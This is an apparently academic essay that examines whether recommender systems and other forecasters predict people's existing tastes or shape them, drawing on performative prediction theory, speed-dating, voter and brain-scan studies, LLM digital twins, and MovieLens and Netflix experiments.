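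Once we count a model's influence on listeners, the model with the smallest error is different from the stable one. It would show folk fans a prediction of 83%, and about 77% of them would like the song. This prediction is further from the result, but the exaggeration makes listeners more alike and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, which reduces error by finding existing patterns, from steering, which reduces it by changing people's behaviour. Steering is a small mathematical counterpart to Zuboff's argument that firms move from predicting behaviour to causing it.

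A company can end up with a stable model without aiming for one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the penalty for errors has a suitable shape and people don't react too sharply to changes in the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to any algorithm that learns continually from new data and whose average penalty approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The paper cites recommender systems as a natural case because companies train new models on data that earlier models influenced.

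A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when a forecast of heavy traffic keeps drivers at home. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made accurate economic forecasting generally impossible. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence the outcome and still match it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed how to find such forecasts efficiently. Someone who saw only the forecasts and the results might think the forecaster had no influence and was "just a great predictor".

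Perdomo also constructed an extreme case in which nothing distinguishes one person from another, and the share of people who have the outcome is always within one percentage point of the probability the forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces about 50%, switching at random between exactly 50% and slightly more, about half the people have the outcome. These forecasts pass every calibration test that varies smoothly with the prediction, but explain none of the differences in people's outcomes. If the forecaster announced 100% instead, 99% would have the outcome. The forecasts are accurate even though there are no individual tastes for the forecaster to discover.

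This case is constructed, and real listeners do differ. But it shows that we can't infer from calibration alone that a system has found something that was already in people.

The mathematics of performative prediction also doesn't specify how a prediction changes an outcome. If a high score puts a song at the top of the page and more people play it as a result, the prediction is performative even if nobody's tastes have changed. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes two routes from a person's features to the outcome, one direct and one through the prediction. If a service always shows the same prediction to people with the same features, the two routes are hard to separate using its logs, because the features and the prediction always change together.

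The original framework also assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of cases, which leaves out people whom last year's recommendations changed permanently. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) models this lasting change. Its recommender learns from the response to each recommendation and treats tastes as fixed, while users' tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. Under certain conditions, the recommender still learns the population's preferences correctly. When it sticks more closely to what already seems to work, it can also push users' tastes apart. The result means that a system could shape tastes and still be accurate, even if its designers had assumed that tastes never change. It is not evidence that real systems shape anyone's tastes, because the paper assumes that recommendations do so.

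### Fixed tastes and changing experience

Some economists would reject the idea that a service changes tastes. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) propose that tastes don't change arbitrarily or differ much between people. They argue that when behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes, broadly defined to include the value of people's time and skills.

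Music is one of their main cases. Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a person hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that what people want is music appreciation, which they produce for themselves:

music appreciation = M(time spent on music, music capital)

Music capital is the skill and experience that people build up by listening. As it grows, each hour of listening produces more appreciation. Because appreciation then takes less time, people consume more of it, although they value it exactly as they did before.

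They treat advertising similarly, rejecting John Kenneth Galbraith's view that it creates desires. They argue that an advertisement changes what people know, or think they know, about a product. Suppose a concert ticket costs £40 and a buyer expects one good evening from it. If an advertisement convinces her that the concert is worth two good evenings, the price of a good evening falls to £20, and she is more likely to buy a ticket even though her tastes haven't changed.

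On this view, the 8-point gap in the song example came from informing. The 40-point gap probably came from differences in listening experience, since people's underlying tastes are much the same.

The main objection is that this method can explain away any change of taste. If someone starts to enjoy a kind of music, an economist can always say that the person's music capital has grown, and nobody measures music capital separately. Bradley (2009) argues in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* that the assumptions needed to keep tastes fixed may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. Stigler and Becker say that heroin users want euphoria and that past use makes it harder to produce, so they may take more heroin even as they get less euphoria. But heroin is a particularly awkward case for the method because it acts directly on the brain, and it would be surprising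 if it left everything a person fundamentally wants unchanged.

Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis can't be proved directly, and that they have partly translated unstable tastes into other variables. They defend it as useful. For example, it predicts that older people will change their habits less than the young when their surroundings change, because they have fewer years to benefit from new skills. Such predictions give economists a reason to use the theory, but its assumption about tastes may still be false.

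Even if Stigler and Becker are right, a service can still shape what someone likes. Suppose it plays someone ambient music for six months, and she comes to love a piece that would have bored her at the start. The piece and her beliefs about it are the same, but she likes it more because of what the service played her. By the definition above, the service shaped her liking, even though Stigler and Becker would say that her tastes are the same and her music capital has grown.

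### Steering what people learn about their own tastes

Even if tastes are fixed, people have to find out what theirs are, and someone else may choose the experiences they learn from. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) model this in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*. A consumer's true tastes never change, but she knows only her estimates of them. A provider chooses combinations of goods, or of features within a good, for her to experience. She then revises her estimates based on how much more or less she enjoyed each combination than she expected.

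In an invented case that follows their equations, a listener has heard one song with only guitar and one with only brass. Her true enjoyment of each instrument is 6 points, but she was in a good mood for the first song and a bad mood for the second, so she now expects 8 points from guitar and 4 from brass. The provider then plays her a song with equal amounts of both. She expects 12 points of enjoyment and gets 12 on average, so she has no reason to revise either estimate. If the provider keeps playing equal mixtures, she can listen for years without getting evidence that she enjoys the two instruments equally.

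She would learn from hearing a brass song, because she would expect 4 points and get 6 on average. The model's updating rule would then raise her estimate for brass to 5. Della Lena and colleagues prove that a consumer learns her tastes fastest by experiencing goods one at a time, equally often.

The provider can even make one of her mistakes worse. Suppose the third song it plays her has one and a half times as much brass as guitar. She expects 14 points and gets 15. She can't tell which instrument accounts for the extra point, so she raises her estimates for both. Brass goes up to about 4.4, which is closer to the truth, but guitar, which she already rated too high, goes up to about 8.2.

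These strategies require the provider to know where her estimates are wrong. A provider that doesn't know this can still slow her learning by offering more of the combinations she has experienced most, since she learns little from them. It can speed up her learning by offering combinations she has barely experienced. Della Lena and colleagues compare the first approach to best-seller lists and the second to Spotify's Discover Weekly playlist.

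A profit-seeking firm could benefit from either correcting a consumer's mistakes about what she likes or preserving them. In one model, a monopolist who knows the consumer's tastes and mistakes, and who cares enough about future sales, will help her discover an undervalued product if its true value would earn the firm more than her current favourite does. If her mistaken enthusiasm for the favourite earns the firm more, the firm protects that enthusiasm.

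These results are theoretical. Della Lena and colleagues also applied their equations to 680 films, using box-office earnings as a stand-in for enjoyment, but only as an illustration. The model assumes that tastes are fixed, so it can't be used to test whether they are. But it provides another explanation for some of the shifting and inconsistent choices that psychologists take as evidence that people construct their preferences. People may be learning about fixed tastes from experiences that are hard to disentangle.

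In the guitar and brass case, the provider never shapes the listener's tastes. But she will keep picking guitar songs over brass songs she would enjoy just as much. A system that predicts she will choose guitar will keep being right, partly because of the songs the provider chose for her.

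## Whether tastes can be predicted before people know them

A music service can predict someone's choices without detecting a taste she already had, because it also chooses what she hears. It can also succeed by, for example, recommending songs that almost everyone likes. A study that claims to have predicted a latent preference has to rule out these explanations.

### What would count as evidence

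A prediction is evidence of a latent preference only if it meets four conditions:

- The forecaster makes it before the person has any contact with the item. Otherwise it may rely on a liking that is just starting to form.
- It is sealed, so it can't change how she responds.
- It is more accurate than a prediction from the item's general popularity. If 80% of people like a song, a forecaster who says "she'll like it" about everyone is right 80% of the time and knows nothing about anyone.
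- It is more accurate than her own forecast. If she reads a description of the song and correctly says she would love it, she already knew about her taste.

Researchers often don't compare a recommender's predictions with people's own forecasts. That comparison requires asking people how much they expect to like things they haven't tried, as researchers did in one project with users of the film site MovieLens.

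The comparison with popularity has to allow for people as well as items, since some people like nearly everything. Psychologists who study attraction split a rating into parts:

rating = overall average + how keen this person generally is + how well liked this item generally is + what is specific to this pair

Suppose songs get an average of 5 on a nine-point scale. A listener usually rates songs one point higher than other people do, and one song usually gets 1.5 points more than others. A forecaster who knows nothing about her taste would predict that she will give it 7.5. If she gives it a 9, the remaining 1.5 points are specific to her and that song. In matrix factorisation, the corrections for generous raters and popular items cover the general parts, and the product of the user and item vectors is meant to predict the specific part. A latent preference for one kind of song over another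 would appear in that specific part.

### Attraction between strangers

Dating companies claim to predict the pair-specific part. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), tested whether it can be predicted from what people say about themselves before they meet. They recruited 163 undergraduates in 2005 and 187 in 2007. Each student spent half an hour answering questions about their personality, values, well-being, looks and what they wanted in a partner. The answers gave 182 measures for the 2005 group and 112 for the 2007 group.

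A week or two later, the students each went on about twelve four-minute speed-dates. After each date, they rated how much they liked the other person, how sexually attracted they were and how likely they were to say yes. There was plenty of pair-specific variation to predict. It made up about 35% of the variation in these ratings, more than either general part.

Joel and colleagues used random forests, a machine-learning method that averages the results of thousands of decision trees. It can pick up combinations of traits that nobody specified in advance, for example that extraverts appeal mostly to people with low self-esteem. The ranges below cover both groups of students and three ways of selecting the questions:

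| Part of the rating | Share of its variation that the answers predicted |
|---|---|
| How keen a student was on dates in general | 5% to 18% |
| How much dates in general liked a student | 18% to 27% |
| A man's particular desire for one woman | −5% to 0% |
| A woman's particular desire for one man | −3% to 1% |

A negative figure means that the model did worse than guessing the average for every pair. Models trained on the 2005 students and tested on the 2007 students gave similar results. Their predictions correlated at 0.19 with the 2007 students' general keenness and at 0.26 with those students' general appeal. For pair-specific desire, the correlations were −0.06 for men and 0.02 for women.

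The students gave their answers before they met, and none of them saw a prediction. But the predictions were no better than ones based only on how keen and how popular each student was in general.

The method seems to have been adequate. It found combinations of traits in simulated data when Joel and colleagues had put them there. It also predicted 16% to 29% of the pair-specific part from what the students reported just after each date, especially how much chemistry they had felt. Reporting chemistry is almost the same as reporting desire, so this is hardly a forecast, but it suggests that the pair-specific part was more than noise.

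Joel and colleagues accept that better questions might exist, or that attraction might depend on many small combinations, which would take thousands of people to detect. The students in their study were also similar in age and background. In a more varied group, age and religion might have predicted some of the matches.

Eastwick, Joel and colleagues later followed 208 single people for seven months and collected their reports on 1,065 potential partners (*Predicting Romantic Interest during Early Relationship Development*, 2021). They found only modest support for the idea that certain kinds of people are drawn to certain kinds of partners.

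The students may have had latent preferences for particular strangers that the questionnaires did not detect, but it seems at least as likely that much of the desire formed during the four minutes. A recommender system would have used different information, starting with each student's ratings of earlier dates and then finding other students with similar ratings. The study shows that people's descriptions of themselves poorly predict this kind of liking, but it does not show whether their past reactions would predict it better.

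### Which jokes a person finds funny

Jokes are easier for a recommender to work with because many people can rate the same joke. *Making sense of recommendations* (2019), by Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, compared how well a recommender system and human judges predicted which jokes a person would find funny. *It's No Joke*, a blog post that quotes a Forbes article, describes a test with 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends. The recommender predicted more accurately than strangers, friends and family did.

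This is surprising, since a husband has years of evidence about what makes his wife laugh. But a system could predict her ratings better than he does without knowing anything specific to her. Some jokes are funnier than others to nearly everyone, and a system with many people's ratings can identify them. The husband has to guess which jokes those are, and he may give too much weight to his wife's dislike of puns. The system would have to predict her ratings better than a simple ranking of the jokes by average rating does to show that it had found something specific to her.

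Predicting a person's amusement better than her spouse can is also different from predicting it better than she could herself. Her own forecast would be awkward to collect, because she finds out whether a joke is funny by reading it. She could still forecast from a description, such as "a pun about a dentist", though she might do it badly. Yeomans and colleagues have good evidence that software can predict people's amusement better than those close to them can, but this doesn't show that people would have been surprised by their own reactions.

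### People who say they are undecided

Predictions about undecided people require prior contact, but they may reveal preferences people can't report. Galdi, Arcuri and Gawronski (2008), in *Automatic Mental Associations Predict Future Choices of Undecided Decision-Makers*, tested this in Vicenza, an Italian city divided over plans to enlarge a US military base.

The researchers asked 129 residents whether they were for enlarging the base, against it or undecided, and asked them ten questions about the likely consequences. The residents also did a timed task in which they sorted pleasant words, unpleasant words and pictures of the base. In tasks of this kind, people press one key for some categories and another for the rest. Someone who is faster when the base shares a key with pleasant words than when it shares one with unpleasant words presumably associates the base with good things, regardless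 of what they say about it. The residents repeated everything a week later.

All 96 people who had taken a side gave the same answer again, and their survey answers predicted it. For the 33 undecided people, the sorting task predicted the later answer (p = 0.01), while the survey answers were not a statistically significant predictor (p = 0.10). The undecided people's associations also predicted how their stated beliefs changed during the week.

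Only 19 of the 33 had taken a side by then, nine for the enlargement and ten against, so the result depends on very few people. The two p-values also don't show that the task predicted better than the survey, because a difference of that size can easily arise by chance in such a small group.

Galdi and colleagues conclude that people have sometimes "already made up their mind, even though they do not know it yet", but their explanation supports a weaker claim. They suggest that a person with pleasant associations with the base interprets mixed news in its favour, and so comes to support the enlargement. If so, she formed the preference during the week, and at the start she was only disposed to form it. In a later study by three of the same researchers and a colleague, undecided people chose to read information that matched their associations, which fits this explanation.

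Larger studies have given the sorting task less credit. Friese, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Do Implicit Attitudes Predict Actual Voting Behavior Particularly for Undecided Voters?*, compared a similar task with people's stated feelings before two national elections. In the American study, they asked people how warm or cold they felt towards each candidate on a scale from 0 to 10. In the German study, people said which coalition and which candidate for chancellor they preferred, and how strongly. The table gives the share of undecided voters whose later vote each measure classified correctly:

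| Election | Undecided voters | Timed task | Stated feelings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 2008, candidates | 303 | 71.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Germany 2009, party camps | 202 | 70.3% | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| Germany 2009, candidates | 210 | 65.7% | 64.3% | 67.1% |

The task predicted votes slightly better than stated feelings did only for the German candidates. In the American election, adding the task to stated feelings did not increase the share of votes classified correctly. Friese and colleagues did not repeat the Vicenza study, and they point out that people have had years to form views about parties and candidates. Associations may matter more on issues people have thought less about.

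Raccuia (2016) followed that suggestion in *Single-Target Implicit Association Tests (ST-IAT) Predict Voting Behavior*, which studied Swiss referendums, including a bitterly contested one on immigration. Among undecided voters, the timed task and stated attitudes predicted votes equally well. Raccuia concluded that such tasks may be more useful for single issues than for elections, though less useful than researchers had hoped.

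Lundberg and Payne (2014), in *Decisions among the Undecided*, used a different task with 2,013 voters from a nationally representative American sample. Each voter saw a candidate's face for 75 milliseconds, followed by a Chinese character, and judged whether the character was pleasant. Liking the candidate tends to make the character seem more pleasant. These reactions predicted votes about equally well for confident and unconfident voters, after controlling for stated liking. Lundberg and Payne suggest that when people judge whether they have made up their minds, they consult their considered opinions and overlook their gut feelings. Consistent with this, voters' confidence rose with the strength of their stated opinions but not with the strength of their gut reactions.

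So some undecided people probably do have leanings that they don't mention when they call themselves undecided. But a pollster could learn about most of these leanings by asking a better question. A voter who answers "undecided" may still know how she feels about each candidate. If she rates one 7 for warmth and the other 4, the difference is a good guide to her vote.

### Brain activity before a choice

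Other researchers have tried to predict choices from brain scans taken when people were not choosing anything. In *Neural Responses to Unattended Products Predict Later Consumer Choices* (Tusche, Bode and Haynes, 2010), one group looked closely at pictures of cars in a scanner, while another did a distracting task as the cars appeared outside their focus of attention. Neither group knew that the researchers would later ask which cars they would be willing to buy.

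In *Attended and unattended products direct buying options using the same neural circuits*, Dias (2010) studied two groups of men interested in cars, one of 17 and one of 15. Brain activity in the insula and medial prefrontal cortex predicted their answers with 72% to 76% accuracy, and the predictions were about as accurate for the distracted men as for the attentive ones. Dias thinks this challenges the idea of free will, because an observer might know more about a person's future actions than the person does. But the experiment didn't compare the scans with the men's own forecasts, and men who like cars could probably have said before the scan which models they would want.

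The men also never had to buy anything. Smith, Bernheim and colleagues made this criticism in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (2013) and ran an experiment with real choices. They scanned 35 hungry people looking at pictures of 100 snacks, and excluded eight who moved their heads too much. After the scan, the other 27 were unexpectedly asked to choose between snacks in 50 pairs, knowing that they might have to eat one of their choices. For each person, Smith and colleagues fitted a model to 48 pairs and used it to predict the other two, then repeated this until they had predicted every pair.

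The models predicted choices significantly better than chance for just over half of the participants, getting 68.2% of their choices right. For the others, the models got fewer than 60% right, which was too few to be useful. The 68.2% overstates the method's accuracy, because nobody could tell beforehand whose scans would work. The researchers had also made sure that the participants regularly ate these kinds of snacks. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and leave it to later work to test whether scans predict choices better than asking people what they like.

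In an earlier experiment, published in 2011 by Ifat Levy and colleagues, people lay in a scanner and looked at 20 items, such as DVDs and stationery. They later chose between every possible pair, twice. Smith and colleagues object that the participants also sometimes had to decide during the scan whether to buy one of the items, so they may have been thinking about buying throughout.

Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the data in *Neural Random Utility* and reported that the original method had predicted only 56% of choices correctly overall, but 83% for pairs of items whose brain responses ranked furthest apart. The scans predicted choices barely as well as the items' prices and quality ratings did, although combining the two improved the predictions. Webb and colleagues also found a "startling" amount of measurement error, which makes the link between brain activity and choice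 look weaker than it is, so better scanners might raise the figures. In a related test, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) predicted choices between food packages with up to 61.2% accuracy in *Appearance Matters*.

In all these experiments, the scanner recorded people's responses while they were looking at the items, so the predictions came after they had seen them. The results suggest that the brain starts to evaluate things before a person is asked to choose, and perhaps while they are attending to something else. The results are also consistent with the preference beginning to form when the picture appeared.

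### Digital twins

Developers can now build a "digital twin" of a person by giving a language model a detailed record of what the person has said about themselves and asking it to answer new questions as they would. Joon Sung Park and colleagues did this for 1,052 Americans in a 2024 paper, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. Each participant gave a two-hour interview about their life and then took the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes and behaviour. Participants took the survey again two weeks later.

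The twins, which were given only the interviews, matched about 69% of people's survey answers. When the people repeated the survey, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers, so Park and colleagues describe the twins as 85% as accurate as the people. The adjustment is reasonable, since no forecast can match both of two conflicting answers, but it makes the twins sound more accurate than they were. Twins given only demographic details, such as age, sex and political views, were about 71% as accurate as the people, so most of the twins' accuracy could be achieved without an interview.

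Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues published a more demanding test in 2025. They ran 19 studies with people who had already answered hundreds of questions, and compared their responses with those of their digital twins. Some studies used material that was new to both the people and the twins. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but twins built from demographic details alone were just as accurate. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged only about 0.2, although it was higher for twins built from detailed records than for those built from demographics alone.

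A forecast can be accurate without distinguishing one person from another. If almost everyone rates an advertisement 3 or 4 out of 5, a twin that always answers 3.5 will rarely be far off, but its answers won't show who liked the advertisement more. Correlation measures how well predictions track such differences between people. A correlation of 0.2 is weak, so these twins captured some individual differences but missed most of them. Newer language models may do better.

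Even a much better twin would not settle whether people had latent preferences. Many survey questions are about views people already know they hold, so predicting the answers doesn't reveal preferences they were unaware of. The most useful questions would be about unfamiliar things, and each person would predict her own reaction before trying them.

### When group regularities are enough

Even if a system passed every test, with sealed predictions that beat both popularity and people's own forecasts, this would not prove that people already had the predicted preferences without knowing it. The system could have relied on patterns across people without detecting those preferences in any individual.

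We can predict with great confidence that a baby born in Lyon to French parents will speak French by the age of five. We can do this before she knows any French and without telling her, and she has no prediction of her own. Our prediction is also far better than a guess based on the world's population, most of whom speak no French. We can make it because she is ready to learn whatever language the people around her speak and we know which one that will be, not because she already speaks French without being aware of it.

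Predictions about taste can work in the same way. A statistician with records of thousands of similar children could accurately estimate the chance that a ten-year-old who hates coffee will enjoy it at thirty. The estimate would be different for a child in a family of tea drinkers, but nothing the ten-year-old does now expresses a liking for coffee.

Groups can also be easier to predict than their members. Smith and colleagues predicted the average value participants gave to new snacks better than they predicted individual choices, even though the average included the people whose own scans had been useless for prediction. A person's mood or a lapse in attention can make a prediction about them wrong, but these effects largely cancel out across a group. When a company reports how accurately it predicts an audience, the figure therefore does not show that it can predict individual listeners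 as accurately.

A defender of latent preferences can reply that a recommender system uses what the listener herself has done, whereas the forecast about the baby uses facts about the people around her. This reply is good when the system predicts that she will like a song because she has replayed dozens of others with the same close harmonies, since that preference was already affecting what she listened to. It is weaker when her record is short and the prediction comes mostly from what similar people went on to enjoy. The system could give the song the same score whether those people liked it at once or came to like it after hearing it for weeks at parties that she will soon be going to as well.

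## What recommendations add to what people already expected

Few studies of recommender systems collect people's forecasts of what they will like. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, did so on MovieLens, a non-commercial site where people rate films and get suggestions for others. They also randomly varied which films the site recommended, so their experiment measures what a recommendation adds to what a person already expected.

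### How the experiment worked

For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings. They went down this list three films at a time and randomly put one film from each triple into each of three sets:

- **Withheld:** the site neither recommended the film nor asked the user about it.
- **Asked about:** the site could ask the user how much she expected to like the film, but never recommended it.
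- **Recommended:** the site could recommend the film and could also ask about it.

Films next to each other on the list have almost the same predicted rating, so the three sets were equally promising for each user at the start. The system's skill in choosing films therefore can't explain a difference between the sets.

When a user visited MovieLens, a survey showed her the titles and posters of ten films. If she hadn't seen a film, she gave the rating she expected to give it, from half a star to five stars, and said how sure she was. The survey didn't show the site's prediction or link to more information. She then went to the home page, where the top row displayed eight recommended films with their predicted ratings. The next survey included some of the same films, so the researchers could see whether her expectations had changed. Users can't watch films on MovieLens, so the researchers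 relied on them to report what they had watched elsewhere.

The researchers invited 4,572 users who had each rated between 100 and 3,000 films. Of the 1,452 who enrolled, the main analysis covers the 1,006 who completed at least one survey and stayed for at least a week. The first users joined on 29 March 2021, and the study ended on 31 October. *The Value of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2021) set out the analysis plan on 11 May, about six weeks after the start, and distinguished the effect of bringing a film to someone's attention from any further effect of recommending it.

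### Effects on what people watched

The site never got round to using most of the 750 films. The most informative comparison is therefore within the triples from which it asked about or recommended at least one film, which came to about 30 triples per user. The table gives the share of films that users watched, both in those triples and among all 750 films:

| Films compared | Measure of watching | Withheld | Asked about | Recommended |
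|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples the site used | Stricter | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Triples the site used | Any new rating | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| All 750 films | Stricter | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| All 750 films | Any new rating | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.6% |

On the stricter measure, asking about a film added 0.2 percentage points to the 1.2% for withheld films, and recommending it added a further 1.8 points. The gap between recommended and withheld films was therefore about 2 points, as in the 2022 paper's table of results and the discussion beside it. The paper's introduction gives this gap as 1.8 points, which is the gap between recommended and asked-about films.

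Over the whole study, users watched an average of about one film each from the recommended set, compared with about one for every three users from the withheld set. If recommending a film never put anyone off it, about five in eight of the recommended films that people watched were ones they wouldn't otherwise have watched during that time. When a user loved one of those films, the site had contributed, at least by exposing her to it. She might still have found the film a year later, or loved whatever she would have watched instead.

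The estimate of how much of the increase comes from asking depends greatly on how watching is measured. The looser measure counts any newly rated film as watched, but a survey can prompt someone to rate a film she saw ten years ago. The stricter measure counts a film only if she had earlier marked it as unwatched or gave a viewing date during the study. The stricter measure is the better guide, and by that measure asking has only a small effect.

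Aridor and colleagues treat asking users about a film as exposing them to it, and attribute the additional effect of recommending it mainly to information. But a recommendation gave a film much more exposure than the survey did. In the survey, a user saw the film's poster among nine others and couldn't click on it. A recommended film appeared at the top of the home page, possibly on several visits, with its trailer a click or two away. Some of the further 1.8 points could therefore come from reminding users of the film at a better moment.

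Another comparison used only films from the survey, some of which the site later recommended. Users watched 1.5% of the films it didn't recommend and about 2.7% of those it did. The survey had asked about all these films, so it can't explain the difference of 1.2 percentage points. The extra appearances on the home page still could.

### Effects on what people expected

On average, recommending a film made no detectable difference to how sure users were about it, and it didn't bring their expected ratings any closer to the site's prediction. If recommendations work by informing people, they should have changed these expectations.

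Aridor and colleagues did find an effect that depended on how unsure users had been. On their scale, 0 means completely sure and 1 means completely unsure. They estimated the effect of a recommendation on the distance between a user's expected rating and the site's prediction:

change in distance = 0.046 − 0.101 × how unsure the user was

The distance shrank by 0.055 stars for someone completely unsure and grew by 0.046 stars for someone completely sure, although the increase was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Certainty followed a similar pattern, with the most unsure users becoming slightly surer, by 0.017 on the same scale.

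These changes are in the direction one would expect if recommendations inform people, but they are tiny. The largest shift was about a ninth of the half-star gap between possible answers. The changes also seem too small to explain the extra watching. In the asked-about set, users were about 1 percentage point more likely to watch a film for each additional star of expected liking, and about 2.3 points less likely if they were completely unsure rather than completely sure. If these associations are causal, the changes in the most unsure users would raise watching by about 0.1 points, far less than the 1.2 to 1.8 points that recommendations added.

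The survey could have missed larger changes because users could no longer say how much they expected to like a film once they had watched it. The people most persuaded by a recommendation would therefore have dropped out of the comparison. Aridor and colleagues make this point and regard their test as conservative.

The study also found that recommendations changed expectations most when users were unsure, but increased watching most when users were sure. This is harder to explain if recommendations work only by giving users information. For a film that a user expected to give four stars, the estimates imply that a recommendation raised the chance of watching by about 2.9 percentage points if she was completely sure of her rating and by 0.5 points if she was completely unsure. These figures are rough, but the difference by certainty was statistically significant. One explanation is that many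 recommendations acted as reminders. Someone who has meant to see a film for years, and is confident that she'll enjoy it, may only need to see the poster on a free evening.

The strongest evidence that recommendations inform people comes from what users looked up. Recommending a film raised the chance that a user visited its details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.2%. The page had a trailer, a synopsis, the cast and similar films. Asking about a film in the survey had no such effect. Users who visited the page between two surveys ended up about 0.19 stars closer to the site's prediction than those who didn't, and became surer of their answers. They had chosen to visit, so the page may not have caused all of that change. But it seems likely that recommendations often inform people indirectly, by getting them to watch the trailer.

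*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the study, concludes that informing people matters more than widening the range of films they consider, and that changes in beliefs drive watching particularly among less experienced consumers. The 2022 results support the claim that recommending a film does more than asking about it, but they are weaker evidence about how much of the difference comes from information.

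Users were also more certain about films similar to those they had already watched, which suggests that people learn from watching one film what to expect from others like it. Having received recommendations for similar films made no detectable difference to their certainty. For example, a user apparently has to watch a slow Korean thriller, not just have one recommended to her, to learn much about whether she would like others.

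### How well people forecast their own ratings

In 402 cases, a user stated an expected rating for a film and later watched and rated it. Aridor and colleagues fitted this equation to those cases:

rating after watching = 1.007 × expected rating

They conclude that users' expectations were right on average. The equation has no constant term, so its line has to pass through zero, and the coefficient can be near 1 even if people can't tell the films they'll love from the ones they'll only like. Suppose half the users expect 3.5 stars, the other half expect 4.5, and everyone ends up giving 4. The users who expect more don't like the film more, but the fitted coefficient is still 0.98. A coefficient near 1 therefore shows only that people's forecasts are at about the right level overall.

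The better evidence for that is the R-squared of 0.459, which means users' expectations accounted for about 46% of the variation in their later ratings. People also had some idea of when they might be wrong. Their average error was about 0.3 stars when they were completely sure and nearly 0.9 stars when they were completely unsure.

People often know well how much they will like a film they haven't seen, so a system that predicts a rating of four stars may only match what the user would have predicted. However, some of the 46% doesn't require much self-knowledge, because the analysis didn't separate the user's particular response to the film from how generously they rate films in general and how well liked the film is.

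The larger problem is that the 402 cases include only films that people chose to watch. A user who expects to give ten musicals two stars each might watch none of them. If she would have loved three, her forecasts for those three were badly wrong, but she will never rate them. The data therefore omit the cases in which a system might predict her taste better than she does.

Choosing what to watch can also distort the comparison for the films that remain. Between the survey and the film, a user may read a review or hear a friend's opinion. She will tend to skip films that now sound worse, so those she does watch may turn out better than she first expected. But people are also more likely to watch films they have overrated, which can make the films they watch turn out worse than expected. These effects could roughly cancel out, leaving the average rating close to the forecasts even if people's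 forecasts for films in general were biased. Displayed predictions may also have influenced some of the later ratings.

For these 402 films, Aridor and colleagues knew the site's prediction, the user's forecast and the eventual rating, so they could have tested which forecast was closer. Their paper doesn't report this comparison. Even if the site's prediction was closer, that result would apply only to films that users had picked for themselves.

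### A larger record of expectations

The same researchers later collected expectations on a larger scale and published them in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024). From March 2023 to May 2024, the second row of the MovieLens home page showed each user eight films and asked about them. As in the experiment, users who hadn't seen a film gave an expected rating and said how sure they were. This time the researchers put the questions on the page instead of in a separate survey because they thought people would tire of repeated surveys.

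The researchers chose the eight films from a pool that they renewed every month. The pool favoured popular films but included some that they had picked at random within each genre. Three of the eight were chosen at random from the pool films that the user hadn't rated, four came from the 100 with the highest predicted ratings for that user, and one was a recent release. The data therefore cover films that the system wouldn't have recommended, including some that users expected to dislike.

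Ordinary ratings data don't show whether someone who has never watched a horror film knows she dislikes horror or is unsure about it. Asking what rating she expects to give, and how certain she is, distinguishes the two. If she is certain she would give one star, a recommendation would have to change her mind. If she expects to give three stars but has no confidence in that guess, a good description might be enough to interest her.

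The main weakness is that few people answered. The researchers began with a pool of about 10,000 films and cut it to about 1,100 in July 2023 after seeing the response rates, which gave them more answers about each film. They also warn that people who respond may differ from those who don't. People who enjoy thinking about films they haven't seen are probably better than most at predicting their own reactions. The dataset records every question users ignored, so other researchers can at least study who answered and which films they answered about.

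Unlike the 2021 experiment, this project left the site's recommendations unchanged and did not randomly withhold any films. A rise in users' expectations after a recommendation might therefore be due to the recommendation or to something else that happened the same week, such as a new trailer or an Oscar nomination.

### Which recommendations make a difference on Netflix

A film that MovieLens recommends is still some way from the user's screen. On Netflix, she can start it at once, and recommendations fill most of the page. A team that included Netflix employees built a statistical model of viewing on the service in 2025 and revised it in 2026. Like the MovieLens researchers, they wanted to know why people watch recommended titles more than others, but they divided up the difference in another way:

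- *Selection* accounts for 51.3%. Netflix recommends titles that people were already more likely to watch, so this part of the difference would exist without any recommendations.
- *Exposure* accounts for 6.8%. This is the increase in viewing that an average title would get from a recommendation.
- *Targeting* accounts for 41.9%. This is the further increase that comes from recommending titles to people whose viewing a recommendation will change more than average.

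Suppose, using invented figures, that subscribers watch 11% of the titles Netflix recommends to them and 1% of the others. Of the 10-point difference, about 5.1 points would come from selection, 0.7 from exposure and 4.2 from targeting. Recommendations would cause only the 4.9 points from exposure and targeting, so crediting them with all 10 would overstate their effect by a factor of about two.

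Exposing people to titles may explain more than 6.8% of the difference, because exposure in the model is only the effect of recommending titles without any skill in choosing them. Suppose a subscriber would enjoy a certain Norwegian detective series but has never heard of it. Netflix puts it on her home page, and she watches it. Bringing the series to her attention may have been enough, but the model counts most of this effect as targeting, because the same spot on the page would have done little for an average title. Targeting also includes the effect of anything she infers from seeing the series recommended, and the model doesn't separate this from the effect of learning that the series exists.

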